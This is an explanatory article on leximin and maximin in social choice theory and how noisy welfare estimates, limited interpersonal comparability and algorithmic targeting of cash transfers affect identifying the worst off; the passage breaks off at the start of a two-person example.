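# Leximin with Uncertain Welfare: Comparing People's Well-Being and Finding the Worst Off from Noisy Estimates

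## Leximin and the estimates it depends on

Leximin is a rule for ranking options that prefers the one whose worst-off person is better off. If the worst-off people in two options are equally well off, the rule compares the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. It belongs to social choice theory, the branch of economics and philosophy that studies how to rank states of a society using facts about its members, and is well known largely because of the political philosopher John Rawls.

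Applying leximin requires comparing people's welfare levels, or how well off they are. Nobody observes these levels directly, so governments, charities and, increasingly, computer programs work from estimates such as survey answers, predicted incomes or scores. Errors in these estimates can send help to the wrong person, and they matter more under leximin than under most rules because leximin gives priority to whoever is worst off.

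### How the rule works

Maximin, a simpler rule than leximin, ranks options by the welfare level of the worst-off person and ignores everyone else, even in ties. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, define both rules on lists of welfare levels, one number per person. When each list is sorted from lowest to highest, $u_{(1)}$ is the lowest level in option $u$, $u_{(2)}$ is the next lowest, and so on. Under maximin, $u$ is at least as good as $v$ exactly when $u_{(1)} \geq v_{(1)}$. Under leximin, $u$ is better than $v$ when there is some rank $k$ with $u_{(k)} > v_{(k)}$ and the two lists are equal at every rank below $k$. If the sorted lists are identical, the options are equally good.

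Suppose a town can pay for a clinic or a bus line, and that the choice affects three people as follows.

| | Clinic | Bus line |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 5 | 2 |
| Chloe | 6 | 12 |

The lowest level is 2 in both options, so they tie under maximin. Leximin then compares the second-lowest levels, 5 with the clinic and 4 with the bus line, and ranks the clinic higher. Chloe's much larger gain from the bus line does not affect this ranking. A utilitarian, who adds up the levels, would get 13 for the clinic and 18 for the bus line and choose the bus line.

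Ana is worst off with the clinic, and Ben is worst off with the bus line. Sen (1979) points out in *Equality of What?* that leximin gives priority to a position, not to a named individual, so applying it here means comparing Ana's level with the clinic to Ben's level with the bus line. A small change can reverse the result. If Ben's level with the bus line were 3 instead of 2, both rules would choose the bus line. Of the basic axioms that Blackorby and Bossert list, leximin violates only continuity, which requires that small changes in levels not produce large changes in the ranking.

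Maximin has a different defect, which is why most theorists who favour the worst off prefer leximin. If Chloe could gain without anyone else losing, maximin would rank the outcomes with and without her gain equally, while leximin would rank the outcome with her gain higher.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, states leximin under the name "lexical difference principle" and cites Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). He doubts that the tie-breaking steps would matter in practice, since a large benefit to the better off can usually be made to help the worse off too. His principle applies more narrowly than leximin does in economics. It covers a society's basic institutions and representative members of social positions, and it measures their prospects by an index of "primary social goods" (rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth), not by welfare.

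Rawls avoided the name "maximin" for his principle of fairness because it already belonged to a rule for choice under uncertainty, which recommends the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he insisted that the two are very different. An agent that is unsure who is worst off can easily confuse them, but it can give priority to the worst-off person without assuming the worst about every person's situation.

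### Why give the worst off priority

The usual reason is that many small gains to people who are already better off should not outweigh one person's serious loss. Rawls makes a similar claim at the start of his book, that larger total advantages for the many cannot justify sacrifices forced on a few. He is mainly concerned with liberty there, but his difference principle extends the concern to income and wealth. Under that principle, the better prospects of the well-off are just only if they improve those of the least advantaged. The principle rests on the claim that the family and natural talents people start with are a matter of luck, and that nobody deserves them.

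Sen gives a case that does not depend on Rawls's theory. A disabled man gets half as much utility from any given income as another man does. A planner who maximises the sum of utility will give the disabled man less income because he gets less utility from it, so his lower income adds to the disadvantage he already had. Leximin gives him more income than the other man.

Sen also shows that leximin follows from a few conditions. For two people, a pair of middling levels must be at least as good as a pair of extremes on either side of it. An option must be better than another if each level in it is at least as high as the matching level in the other and some level is higher, regardless of who has which level. The ranking must be complete whatever the levels are, and how it ranks any two options must depend only on the levels in those two.

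Sen himself did not accept the result. Leximin ranks the levels (3, 2) above (4, 1), which many people would accept, but it also ranks (3, 2) above (10, 1), because the size of a gain or loss does not affect the ranking. The worst-off person's interest also prevails over the interests of any number of other people, even a billion. Sen reports a proof that restricting the rule to cases where exactly two people's interests conflict would not soften it, since under the same background conditions the restricted rule entails the full one. *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* reaches absolute priority for the worst off by a different argument. When well-being has several dimensions and the ranking has to respect people's own preferences, even a minimal dislike of inequality leads to it.

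It is disputed whether that makes leximin more credible or its premises less so. Either way, an agent that follows leximin with imperfect information may wrongly take someone to be worst off. It will then override the interests of a million people for the sake of a person who had no special claim.

### Three questions in one

"Who is worst off?" combines at least three questions, and evidence that settles one of them may not help answer the others.

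Who counts as worst off depends first on how welfare is defined. Sen asks his audience to imagine that the disabled man is cheerful by temperament and as happy as his neighbours. Leximin applied to happiness then gives him no priority, and neither does leximin applied to Rawls's index if he has the same rights and income as everyone else. Sen thought that both measures miss the man's need, and he proposed looking at "basic capabilities", meaning what a person is able to do, such as move about. The man may well come last on that measure. A better happiness survey would not settle whether happiness is the right thing to measure.

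Another problem is whether welfare can be compared between people. Even if everyone agrees that welfare is the satisfaction of desires, and Ana and Ben can each tell whether their own desires are better satisfied this year than last, there may be no fact about whether Ana's desires are less satisfied than Ben's. Blackorby and Bossert set out a variant of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem which shows that, without some comparison between people, no ranking can both treat people impartially and approve of every change that benefits everyone. Leximin specifically requires comparisons of people's welfare levels.

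Rawls regarded this as a modest demand. He argued that once we can identify the least advantaged position, we need only know what is better or worse for the people in it, not how far below the others they are. But identifying that position is the hard part, and he conceded that some arbitrariness there seems unavoidable. One of his suggestions was to count everyone with roughly the income and wealth of an unskilled worker, or less. Another, which could pick out different people, was to count everyone with less than half the median.

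Even if a government defines welfare as household consumption, which has a reasonably clear meaning and can be compared between households, it can still give money to the wrong people because its estimates are inaccurate. Governments in poorer countries rarely observe consumption. They often use a proxy means test, which predicts it from such things as housing quality, education and assets. Yamin (2025), in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, cites earlier work on nine African countries in which basic tests of this kind had an average exclusion error of about 72 per cent, meaning that they missed most of the poor households.

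### Estimate, true level and error

A simple model describes the problem of accuracy:

welfare estimate = true welfare level + error.

The estimated welfare of person $i$ is $\hat{w}_i = w_i + e_i$, where $w_i$ is the person's true level and $e_i$ is the error. True levels are numbers on a scale that everyone shares, so the model assumes that welfare has already been defined and that levels can be compared between people. Where those assumptions fail, there is no true level, so the error is undefined.

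In a new example, Ana, Ben and Chloe have true welfare levels of 10, 13 and 20. An agent has one grant, which would raise the recipient's level by 4. The agent's estimates for Ben and Chloe are exact, but its estimate for Ana is 5 too high.

| | True level | Estimate | True level if Ana gets the grant | True level if Ben gets the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Ben | 13 | 13 | 13 | 17 |
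| Chloe | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The agent estimates that the lowest level will be 13 if it helps Ana and 15 if it helps Ben, so it helps Ben. The actual lowest level is then 10, but it would have been 13 if the agent had helped Ana. This error is misidentification, which means treating someone as the worst off who is not. The total is 47 either way, so a utilitarian would consider the two choices equally good. Under leximin, helping Ben is worse because the lowest level has priority.

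The extra 5 points could have several causes. The interviewer may have called in an unusually good week, which would be noise (random error that averages to zero over repeated measurement). Ana may understate her troubles whenever anyone asks, a person-specific bias that raises every estimate of her level by the same amount. Or the agent may rely on a poor proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for welfare. For example, it may score people by the quality of their housing, and Ana lives in a solid house that her parents left her but skips meals.

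The arithmetic is the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Averaging four independent interviews halves the typical size of the noise but leaves the bias unchanged. Inspecting Ana's roof, however carefully, does not show what she eats.

An error is harmful only if it changes the order. The agent places Ben below Ana when $e_{\text{Ana}} - e_{\text{Ben}} > w_{\text{Ben}} - w_{\text{Ana}}$, which here means when her error exceeds his by more than 3. An error that raises all three estimates equally is harmless, however large. An error of 5 in either direction on Chloe's estimate is also harmless, because she remains last in line for help. The order depends on how the differences between people's errors compare with the gaps between their true levels. In a large population, many more people are close enough to the lowest level that an error could place them there.

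### When a program does the ranking

A social worker with a dozen families can check a doubtful figure against what she sees in their homes, but a program that ranks a whole population often has one score per person and nothing to check it against. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) puts the number of people reached by direct cash transfers in 2020 at 1.36 billion, across 962 programs. In the targeted scheme it models, households qualify when their predicted welfare falls below a cutoff set by the program's capacity.

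Scores can also identify people who have not asked for help. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes models that use county, state and court records to predict which tenants facing eviction will need homelessness services in the next twelve months, whether or not they have sought help. This can reach people in need whom schemes that wait for applications would miss. But it also makes selection depend more on the score, without the other evidence that an application and an interview might have provided.

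*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, by Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, compared predictions from mobile phone data with proxy means tests and the judgement of local communities in Bangladesh and Togo. The proxy means tests were the most accurate, but the phone-based method was more cost-effective when the budget was small relative to the number of households screened. An earlier version of the paper describes the task in Bangladesh as selecting the 22,000 poorest households for transfers of 300 dollars each. Automated scoring is therefore most attractive when a programme screens many households and helps few. In that case, the decision depends on the most extreme scores, which are also the most likely to be extreme because of errors.

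*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) derives a formula for the share of the worst off that a ranking by predicted welfare finds when outcomes and errors are both normally distributed. If a program selects the fifth of the population with the lowest predicted welfare, and its predictions account for a quarter of the variation in true outcomes, it finds about 44 per cent of the people who are truly in the bottom fifth. Choosing at random would find 20 per cent of them. The researchers estimate that most current systems account for less of the variation, around a fifth.

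Unlike the model above, theirs treats the true outcome as the prediction plus an independent error. This suits a prediction that a statistician has already pulled towards the average. A raw measurement, such as a single interview, fits "estimate = true level + error" better. Their aim is also less demanding than leximin's, because they only need to find members of a badly-off group, and no one in the group has priority over the rest.

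Yamin's planner is closer to leximin. It minimises squared distances from the poverty line. When it knows every income but cannot afford to close every gap, it lifts the poorest household to the level of the next poorest, then raises both together. Leximin applied to incomes would divide the budget the same way. But when incomes are predicted, a program that treats the predictions as exact concentrates its money on the households with the largest predicted shortfalls, and Yamin observes that those shortfalls often partly reflect noise.

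The definition of leximin does not prevent this. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024), which uses leximin to compare computer systems by how they treat their worst-served users, notes that the rule is not statistical by definition, although estimates of the worst case are still uncertain. An agent that applies the rule directly to its estimates will give the lowest score absolute priority, whether the next score is 5 points higher or 0.01 points higher, and whether the estimate is based on ten years of records or on a single unusually bad afternoon.

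## What leximin must be able to compare

An agent that gives absolute priority to the lowest score assumes that a lower score means a worse-off person. If Ana answers 3 on a life-satisfaction survey and Ben answers 4, Ana may be worse off, or she may rate her life more strictly. Social choice theorists ask which changes to a set of welfare numbers would preserve all the real information in them. A sound rule gives the same ranking before and after any such change. Leximin passes this test only under some assumptions about the numbers, and these differ from the assumptions that adding up welfare requires.

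### Numbers that carry the same information

For example, a day at 20°C (68°F) is warmer than a day at 10°C (50°F) on both scales, so "warmer" is a real comparison. The first temperature is twice the second in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, so "twice as warm" reflects only the choice of scale.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, apply the same test to welfare. They treat two sets of welfare numbers as equivalent when they contain the same information, and a comparison is meaningful if it is true in every equivalent set or false in every one. Informational invariance requires a rule to rank the options identically in all equivalent sets, so that what happens to people doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

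Which sets are equivalent depends on what one assumes about welfare. Theorists express each assumption as a class of transformations, which are changes one can make to the numbers without losing information. The more transformations an assumption allows, the less information the numbers carry. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, set out six assumptions, of which four matter most for leximin. In the table, $u$ is person $i$'s number in any option, and an increasing function always gives a larger output for a larger input.

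| Assumption | Allowed transformation | What one can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal non-comparability | $\varphi_i(u)$, with a different increasing function for each person | One person's levels in different options |
| Unit comparability | $a_i + bu$, with a different constant for each person but the same $b > 0$ | Gains and losses between people |
| Ordinal level comparability | $\varphi(u)$, with the same increasing function for everyone | Levels between people |
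| Full comparability | $a + bu$, with the same $a$ and the same $b > 0$ for everyone | Levels, gains and losses between people |

Under unit comparability, a one-point difference in welfare is the same size for everyone, but each person's scale may start in a different place. Ordinal level comparability puts everyone on one scale with arbitrary spacing, like the Mohs scale of mineral hardness. We can tell from diamond's 10 and ruby's 9 that diamond scratches ruby, but not how much harder diamond is.

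Neither of these two assumptions implies the other. d'Aspremont and Gevers think that, once any comparisons between people are allowed, comparing levels does not really require less information than comparing gains. They mention this supposed difference as a reason someone who finds information hard to obtain might be tempted by leximin.

Sen (1970) showed that if nobody can compare gains between people, knowing how large one of a person's gains is relative to another adds nothing to knowing which options each person is better off in. Blackorby and Bossert explain that this is because a ranking of two options uses only two numbers per person, and a straight-line rescaling can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order.

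A common zero doesn't help either if its position is arbitrary, as d'Aspremont and Gevers prove. If we first halve Ana's numbers and add 1 to everyone's, and then double Ana's new numbers, each step keeps people equal if they were all at zero just before it. But together the two steps raise Ana's numbers by 2 and Ben's by only 1, so her position relative to his changes.

### One choice on four scales

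Suppose Ana and Ben have welfare levels of (2, 5) in option $x$ and (3, 4) in option $y$, with Ana's level first. The table shows how leximin and the sum of welfare rank the two options with these numbers and with three altered versions of them.

| Numbers | $x$ | $y$ | Leximin prefers | Higher sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 5) | (3, 4) | $y$ | Tie, 7 each |
| 4 less for Ben | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | $x$ | Tie, 3 each |
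| All numbers squared | (4, 25) | (9, 16) | $y$ | $x$, by 29 to 25 |
| Ben's numbers divided by 4 | (2, 1.25) | (3, 1) | $x$ | $y$, by 4 to 3.25 |

Unit comparability allows the subtraction. From $x$ to $y$, Ana still gains 1 point and Ben still loses 1, so the sums still tie. But Ben is now the worst off in both options, and leximin ranks $x$ above $y$ because $x$ is better for him. An agent that could compare only gains and losses could not choose between the original numbers and the altered ones, so it could not apply leximin.

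Squaring preserves the order of non-negative numbers, so ordinal level comparability allows it here. Ana still has the lowest number in both options, and leximin still prefers $y$. The sums no longer tie, because Ana's gain is now 5 and Ben's loss is 9. Taking square roots instead would make Ana's gain about 0.32 and Ben's loss about 0.24, so the sum would favour $y$. If only the order of levels is real, there is no fact about whether Ana gains more than Ben loses.

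Dividing Ben's numbers by 4 changes both rankings. Of the four assumptions, only ordinal non-comparability allows this rescaling, so neither rule can be used under that assumption.

### Which errors change the ranking

Errors in welfare estimates change the numbers in the same ways as allowed transformations do. An allowed transformation keeps all the real information about welfare, while an error replaces a true level with a false one. The algebra is the same in both cases, so it also shows which errors each rule can tolerate.

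| Error in the estimates | Example | Effect on leximin | Effect on a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same increasing distortion for everyone | All respondents bunch their answers near the top of the scale | None | Can change the ranking unless the distortion is a straight line |
| A constant for one person | Ben understates his welfare by 4 points whenever anyone asks | Can change the ranking | None |
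| A different scale for one person | Chloe uses the whole scale and Ben uses only the middle of it | Can change the ranking | Can change the ranking |
| Independent noise in each estimate | Each forecast is a little too high or too low at random | Can change the ranking | Can change the ranking, but errors partly offset one another |

Leximin can tolerate a distortion shared by everyone only if it keeps different welfare levels distinct. On a survey whose lowest answer is 0, a person in difficulty and a person in despair may both answer 0. Their answers then don't show which of them is worse off, and leximin starts by comparing the worst off.

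A constant error in one person's estimated welfare is the reverse case, because it cannot change a ranking by sums but can change leximin's ranking. In the choice between (2, 5) and (3, 4), leximin still favours $y$ if we underestimate Ben by less than 2 points. Underestimating him by exactly 2 produces a tie, and underestimating him by more reverses the ranking. Overestimating him by any amount makes no difference, because Ana is the worst off in both options.

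Independent noise can mislead both rules, but in a sum the errors partly cancel. If 100 people's estimates have independent errors of similar size, the typical error in their average is a tenth of the typical error in one estimate. Leximin usually depends on only one or two of the 100 estimates, so the others don't offset errors in those.

A random error can also behave like a constant. If the agent uses a single interview as Ana's starting point in every option, any error in that interview shifts all of her numbers equally. The agent can still tell which option has the larger total, but it may be quite wrong about which one is better for the worst-off person.

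An agent that switches from maximising a sum to following leximin therefore needs to check mainly whether two people with the same number are equally well off, rather than whether a one-point gain means the same for different people.

### The conditions that lead to leximin

Leximin requires level comparisons. Conversely, if levels are all that one can compare between people, a few further conditions leave leximin as the only possible rule. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove this for rules that can handle any set of welfare numbers, using six conditions that include ordinal level comparability.

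Sen's derivation of leximin also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, strong Pareto and anonymity. Under independence, the ranking of two options depends only on people's levels in those two. Under strong Pareto, an option is better if someone gains and nobody loses, which excludes maximin. Blackorby and Bossert replace strong Pareto with the weaker requirement that an option is better if everyone gains, and add continuity. They show that level comparisons then allow only rules that rank options by the level at one fixed position, such as the lowest or the second lowest.

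Anonymity requires the ranking to stay the same when people exchange places, which makes Ana's level in $x$ relevant to Ben's level in $y$.

Separability requires that people whose welfare is the same in every option not affect how the options are ranked. Maximin violates it. If Chloe is at 1 in both $x$ and $y$, maximin ranks the two options equally, since she is the worst off either way. If she is at 10 in both, maximin ranks $y$ higher. Leximin ranks $y$ higher in both cases. Because leximin satisfies separability, an agent using it can rank two options without estimating the welfare of people whom the choice does not affect.

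The last condition, minimal equity, is very weak. It excludes only leximax, the mirror image of leximin, which gives priority to the best-off person.

The proof uses conflicts between two people in which nobody else is affected. In the choice between (3, 4) and (2, 5), Ana is worse off than Ben in both options, but she does better in the first and he does better in the second. A common increasing function can change 2, 3, 4 and 5 into 1, 2, 3 and 1,000. If only the order of levels matters, a rule that ranks (3, 4) above (2, 5) must also rank (2, 3) above (1, 1,000). The function may also change other people's levels, but separability ensures that those levels make no difference. A rule that favors the worse-off person in one such conflict must therefore do so in all of them, and likewise for a rule that favors the better-off person.

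The options can't be equally good either. If (3, 4) and (2, 5) were equally good, (2.5, 4) and (2, 5) would be too, because their numbers are in the same order. Then (3, 4) and (2.5, 4) would be equally good. But Ana is better off in (3, 4) and Ben is no worse off, so (3, 4) is better by strong Pareto.

Always siding with the better-off person leads to leximax, which minimal equity excludes. That leaves the principle of siding with the worse-off person in every two-person conflict of this kind, which d'Aspremont and Gevers describe as extremist. The economist Peter Hammond's equity axiom is weaker, requiring only that the option favouring the worse-off person be at least as good. Together, this axiom and strong Pareto imply the stronger principle. For example, Hammond's axiom makes (2.5, 4) at least as good as (2, 5), and strong Pareto makes (3, 4) better than (2.5, 4), so (3, 4) must be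 better than (2, 5).

The equity principle, independence, strong Pareto and anonymity together imply leximin, with no assumption about what one can compare. Anyone who accepts the equity principle on moral grounds therefore has a reason to follow leximin even when gains and losses are perfectly measurable. Critics of the principle can object that the longer proof derives it from ignorance. If an agent cannot tell whether Ben's loss is 1 point or 997, it may be more sensible to find out than to adopt a rule that gives the same verdict either way.

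Utilitarianism has a parallel proof. Independence, strong Pareto and anonymity lead to the sum of welfare when combined with unit comparability, and to leximin when combined with ordinal level comparability, separability and minimal equity. The sum also satisfies separability and minimal equity, so d'Aspremont and Gevers conclude that the two rules differ only in the information they use.

Blackorby and Bossert report a theorem that limits the choice of rules even under full comparability. With at least three people, any rule that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and minimal equity must either be leximin or prefer the larger sum of welfare whenever the sums differ.

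Rules that give the worse off extra but limited weight need still more information. The Kolm-Pollak rules, for example, rank options by

$$-\sum_i e^{-\gamma u_i},$$

where a larger $\gamma$ gives more priority to low levels. With $\gamma = 1$, this formula ranks (3, 2) above (10, 1). If one divides every level by ten, which full comparability allows, it ranks the second option higher. To use such a rule, an agent must know what a point of welfare amounts to in absolute terms. A compromise between leximin and the sum may be morally attractive, but it is harder to measure than either of them.

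### Finding the worst off and ranking options

Sometimes an agent only needs to know who is currently worst off, for example to decide whom to visit first. With three people, two comparisons are enough. The agent compares any two of them, then compares the worse-off one with the third. Both comparisons are made within the same option, so the agent does not have to compare one person's life under one policy with another person's life under a different policy.

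Ranking two options takes more comparisons. Even under maximin, the agent must find the worst-off person in each option, which takes two comparisons per option, and then compare those two people. Leximin may need further comparisons to break ties.

The final comparison is easy if the same person is worst off in both options. Ana has the lowest level in both (2, 5) and (3, 4), so the agent only has to know that she is better off in $y$. Rawls's claim that we need to know only what is better or worse for the least advantaged is correct in cases like this, but not when the choice changes who is worst off, as it did with the clinic and the bus line.

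The two tasks are also sensitive to different errors. Suppose the forecasts for $x$ come from a consultant who rates everyone 2 points too high, while the forecasts for $y$ are accurate. The agent then compares (4, 7) with (3, 4). It correctly identifies Ana as the worst off in each option but wrongly prefers $x$, which is worse for her.

### When only some comparisons are possible

In practice, we can compare the well-being of some pairs of people but not others, whereas the cases so far have assumed that we can compare everyone or no one. The mathematician Marcus Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, imagines Zara, who is healthy and safe with her family and friends around her, and Juan, who is dying of haemorrhagic fever. Hardly anyone would doubt that Zara is better off. If both were healthy and lived in similar circumstances, it might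 be impossible to say who was better off.

Sen (1970) proposed a theory of partial comparability for gains and losses. It allows a range of weights for how much a unit of one person's welfare counts against a unit of another's, and ranks one option above another only if the first is better under every weight in the range. Suppose a unit of Ana's welfare counts for between half and twice as much as a unit of Ben's. A policy that gives Ana 1 point and takes 3 from Ben makes things worse, because her gain is worth at most 2 of his points. If Ben loses only 1 point, the policy is better under some weights and worse under others, so the theory doesn't rank it. The theory counts only changes that harm nobody as improvements if the weights have no limits, and it becomes ordinary utilitarianism if the range narrows to a single weight.

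Leximin needs a similar theory for levels, and Pivato supplies one. He assumes that each person's own situations are always comparable, but that some comparisons between people are missing. A comparison may be missing because nobody knows the answer or because there is no answer. He compares these two cases to asking which of two distant events happened first. In classical physics, either one came first or they were simultaneous, even if nobody can measure it, while in special relativity there may be no fact of the matter.

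Further interviews might reveal the answer to a comparison if one exists, but they are a waste of money if none does. Gaps in the ordering can also arise for a single person, whose choices may be too inconsistent to show which of two lives is better for them. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2012) argue that even then, an incomplete ordering of personal situations can support judgements about distribution.

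Pivato's approximate version of maximin ranks option $y$ at least as high as option $x$ if, for every person in $y$, someone in $x$ is clearly no better off than that person. The same person in $x$ can be matched to several people in $y$. If any two people's well-being can be compared, this gives the same ranking as ordinary maximin, since the worst-off person in $x$ can be matched to everyone in $y$.

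Under mild technical conditions, $y$ is at least as good as $x$ in Pivato's sense exactly when maximin ranks it so on every complete welfare scale that agrees with the comparisons one can make. He defines a version of leximin by requiring leximin to give the same answer on all of these scales. His later work provides axioms for both rules. *Aggregation of incomplete ordinal preferences with approximate interpersonal comparisons* (Pivato 2010) allows people's own preferences to be incomplete too, and *Social welfare with incomplete ordinal interpersonal comparisons* (Pivato 2013) defines and characterises maximin and leximin for incomplete comparisons of levels.

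### Acting on an incomplete ranking

A three-person example, adapted from one of Pivato's models, shows how gaps arise and what an agent can do about them. Everyone's units are the same size, but the starting points of their scales may differ by a limited amount, here up to 2 points for any two people. We can therefore tell which of two people is better off only if their numbers are more than 2 points apart.

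| | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Chloe | 10 | 10 | 8 |

If the numbers are correct as they stand, the lowest level is 4 in $y$ and 3 in $x$, so leximin ranks $y$ above $x$. But those levels belong to different people, Ben in $y$ and Ana in $x$, and they are only 1 point apart. If Ben's scale starts 2 points too high relative to Ana's, his level in $y$ is really 2, and leximin ranks $x$ above $y$. Since the possible scales give different results, the ranking is incomplete.

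Being unable to rank $x$ and $y$ is not the same as a tie. If they were equally good, any improvement to $x$ would make it better than $y$. But suppose $x^+$ is the same as $x$ except that Ana's level is 3.5. Ben's level in $y$ is now only half a point higher than Ana's, so the agent still cannot rank $x^+$ and $y$. An agent that treats every gap as a tie might switch from $x^+$ to $y$, and later from $y$ to $x$. Ana would end up worse off than she was at the start, and nobody would be better off. To avoid this, the agent has to remember which options it has given up and refuse any that is worse than one of them.

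Leximin ranks $z$ above both $x$ and $y$ on every possible scale. Everyone in $z$ is clearly better off than Ana is in $x$. Moving from $y$ to $z$ leaves Ana's level unchanged, raises Ben's by 2 and lowers Chloe's by 2, but Chloe is still clearly better off than either Ana or Ben was in $y$. Maximin, however, ranks $y$ and $z$ equally on scales where Ana is the worst-off person in $y$, because her level is 5 in both.

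The agent can choose $z$ without learning how $x$ compares with $y$. A utilitarian with the same data could compare all three options but would have no reason to choose one over another, because the total is 19 in each and moving the starting point of anyone's scale changes all three totals equally.

If $z$ is not available, the agent can still work out what it needs to know. Chloe's level is 10 in both $x$ and $y$, so by separability the agent can ignore her. Ana and Ben each do better in a different option, so the ranking depends on whether Ben in $y$ is better off than Ana in $x$. Leximin ranks $y$ above $x$ unless Ben's numbers are at least 1 point too high relative to Ana's. An agent with money for one more investigation should spend it on that comparison. If there is no fact about who is better off, leximin does not rank the two options, and the agent must choose on other grounds.

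Some conclusions do not depend on choosing leximin. Pivato, who borrows the setting from the economist John Harsanyi, imagines a spare ticket to a Chopin concert that could go to either Isolde or Jack. Isolde adores Chopin, Jack would merely prefer the concert to an evening at home, and their lives are otherwise about equally good. It seems reasonable that Isolde would be worse off than Jack if neither had the ticket, and better off than Jack if both had one. Both the lower and the higher of the two welfare levels are therefore higher if Isolde gets the ticket than if Jack does. Every ranking in Pivato's framework that is impartial and counts a change that benefits everyone as an improvement must therefore place giving the ticket to Isolde at least as high as giving it to Jack.

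If Isolde is instead so unhappy that she will be worse off than Jack whoever gets the ticket, and they want it equally, the argument no longer works for every rule. Pivato's version of maximin still favours giving her the ticket.

Rough comparisons can also rule out many options. Pivato considers two people bargaining over a set of possible welfare levels, with starting points that may differ by up to $\delta$. His version of maximin keeps only the efficient outcomes that leave the two people's numbers no more than $\delta$ apart. If they are dividing 100 points and $\delta$ is 10, the remaining divisions range from 45 and 55 to 55 and 45. Better information about their scales narrows that range. With no comparisons, every division of the full 100 points would remain.

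If an agent fills the remaining gaps by assigning probabilities to the possible scales and ranking options by their expected value, this tends to change the rule as well as the information. *Risky social choice with incomplete or noisy interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2013) studies a planner whose rankings of risky prospects satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. In one model, some comparisons between people are missing. In the other, the comparisons exist, but the planner doesn't know them and treats them as random. Both models lead to a utilitarian rule. To combine probabilities with leximin, an agent has to give up at least one of the assumptions behind that result.

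## Where comparisons of welfare levels could come from

Even an incomplete ranking needs some comparisons between people. The orthodox view in economics is that evidence cannot supply any. If so, an agent that follows leximin must base its comparisons on something else, such as a moral judgement or a convention, and who ranks as worst off depends on that choice.

### The case against comparing people

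*Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) quotes the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1932, "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people."

The argument begins with the claim that people's choices reveal only their own rankings. If Ana chooses an orange over a banana and a banana over an apple, we can give the three fruits any numbers in that order. Her choices between lotteries reveal more. If she is indifferent between a banana and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of an orange and a 30 per cent chance of an apple, the banana lies 70 per cent of the way from the apple to the orange on her scale. But we can still choose any zero point and any unit for her scale, and for Ben's. List shows that even a complete record of such choices would not let us compare their welfare levels or gains.

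The sceptic adds that nothing else can align the two scales, since Ana and Ben cannot feel each other's satisfaction. The economist William Stanley Jevons thought that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, and that if the ratio were the same for everything, nobody could ever detect the difference. Many economists conclude that comparing welfare between people is impossible.

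List agrees that the evidence does not settle these comparisons, but he thinks they are still possible. He borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a foreign speaker agrees with "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit is in view. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine held that no observation of the speaker's behaviour could show which. People translate anyway, because long-standing conventions favour one scheme. Similarly, we can compare people's welfare once we have a rule for aligning their scales and a reason for choosing that rule.

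List describes two such rules. We could declare certain situations equally good for everyone. If extreme deprivation is equally bad for Ana and Ben, and having plenty of everything is equally good for them, their choices between lotteries determine all their other welfare levels, and we have full comparability. Or we could assume that welfare produces the same signs in everyone, in faces, voices, words or brain activity, so that two people who show the same signs count as equally well off. If the signs track welfare levels, this gives ordinal level comparability, which is all leximin needs.

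John Harsanyi defended the assumption about shared signs as good scientific method. He argued that when two people have similar preferences and react alike, there is no reason to suppose that they differ in some hidden way. This is persuasive for people who really are alike. But an agent usually has to compare people who differ in age, language, upbringing and health, and Harsanyi's principle is little help there, even though such people may give the same answer to a survey.

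The assumption could also be false without anyone finding out. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, is inclined to prefer the view that welfare levels, like masses, are properties that exist independently of the things that have them. On that view, two people could share a welfare level, and Ana could be worse off than Ben even if no evidence would reveal it. If she shows less of her unhappiness than he does, every estimate of her welfare will contain a person-specific bias that more data of the same kind cannot expose.

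Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, has a narrower target. He argues against the theory that people are well off to the extent that the world is as they want it to be, whatever they feel. As Weintraub (1996), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, sets it out, the argument has three premises:

- The only way to compare how far different people's preferences are satisfied is the zero-one rule, which gives everyone's best outcome the value 1 and everyone's worst outcome the value 0.
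- The zero-one rule is unfair.
- A theory of welfare is untenable if it does not allow ethically acceptable comparisons between people.

Hausman spends most of his effort on the first premise. A bare ranking has no distances in it, so we generally can't judge whether Jill is better off than Ira by comparing how high each person's situation is in their own ranking. Counting the alternatives above and below each situation does not help, because the count depends on how finely we divide the alternatives, and once we include lotteries there are infinitely many on both sides. We can identify only the top, the bottom and an undifferentiated middle.

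If a person's choices between lotteries yield a scale with a highest and a lowest point, the distances between points on that scale do have meaning. In that case, Hausman thinks the zero-one rule is the only correct one. If neither Jill nor Ira gets anything they want, neither can have less of what they want than the other.

Weintraub replies that Hausman's arguments for the zero-one rule fail, and that Hausman's third premise would also undermine other plausible theories of the good. Even if Hausman is right, he has given a reason to abandon one theory of welfare, not leximin. List notes that comparing people's incomes, or their access to health care or education, raises only practical problems, but these things may not be what matters morally.

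### Two people to rank

Suppose an agent has to decide which of two people is worse off. Dora is poor but content. Emil has twice her income, but he has been unable to walk since an accident.

| | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|
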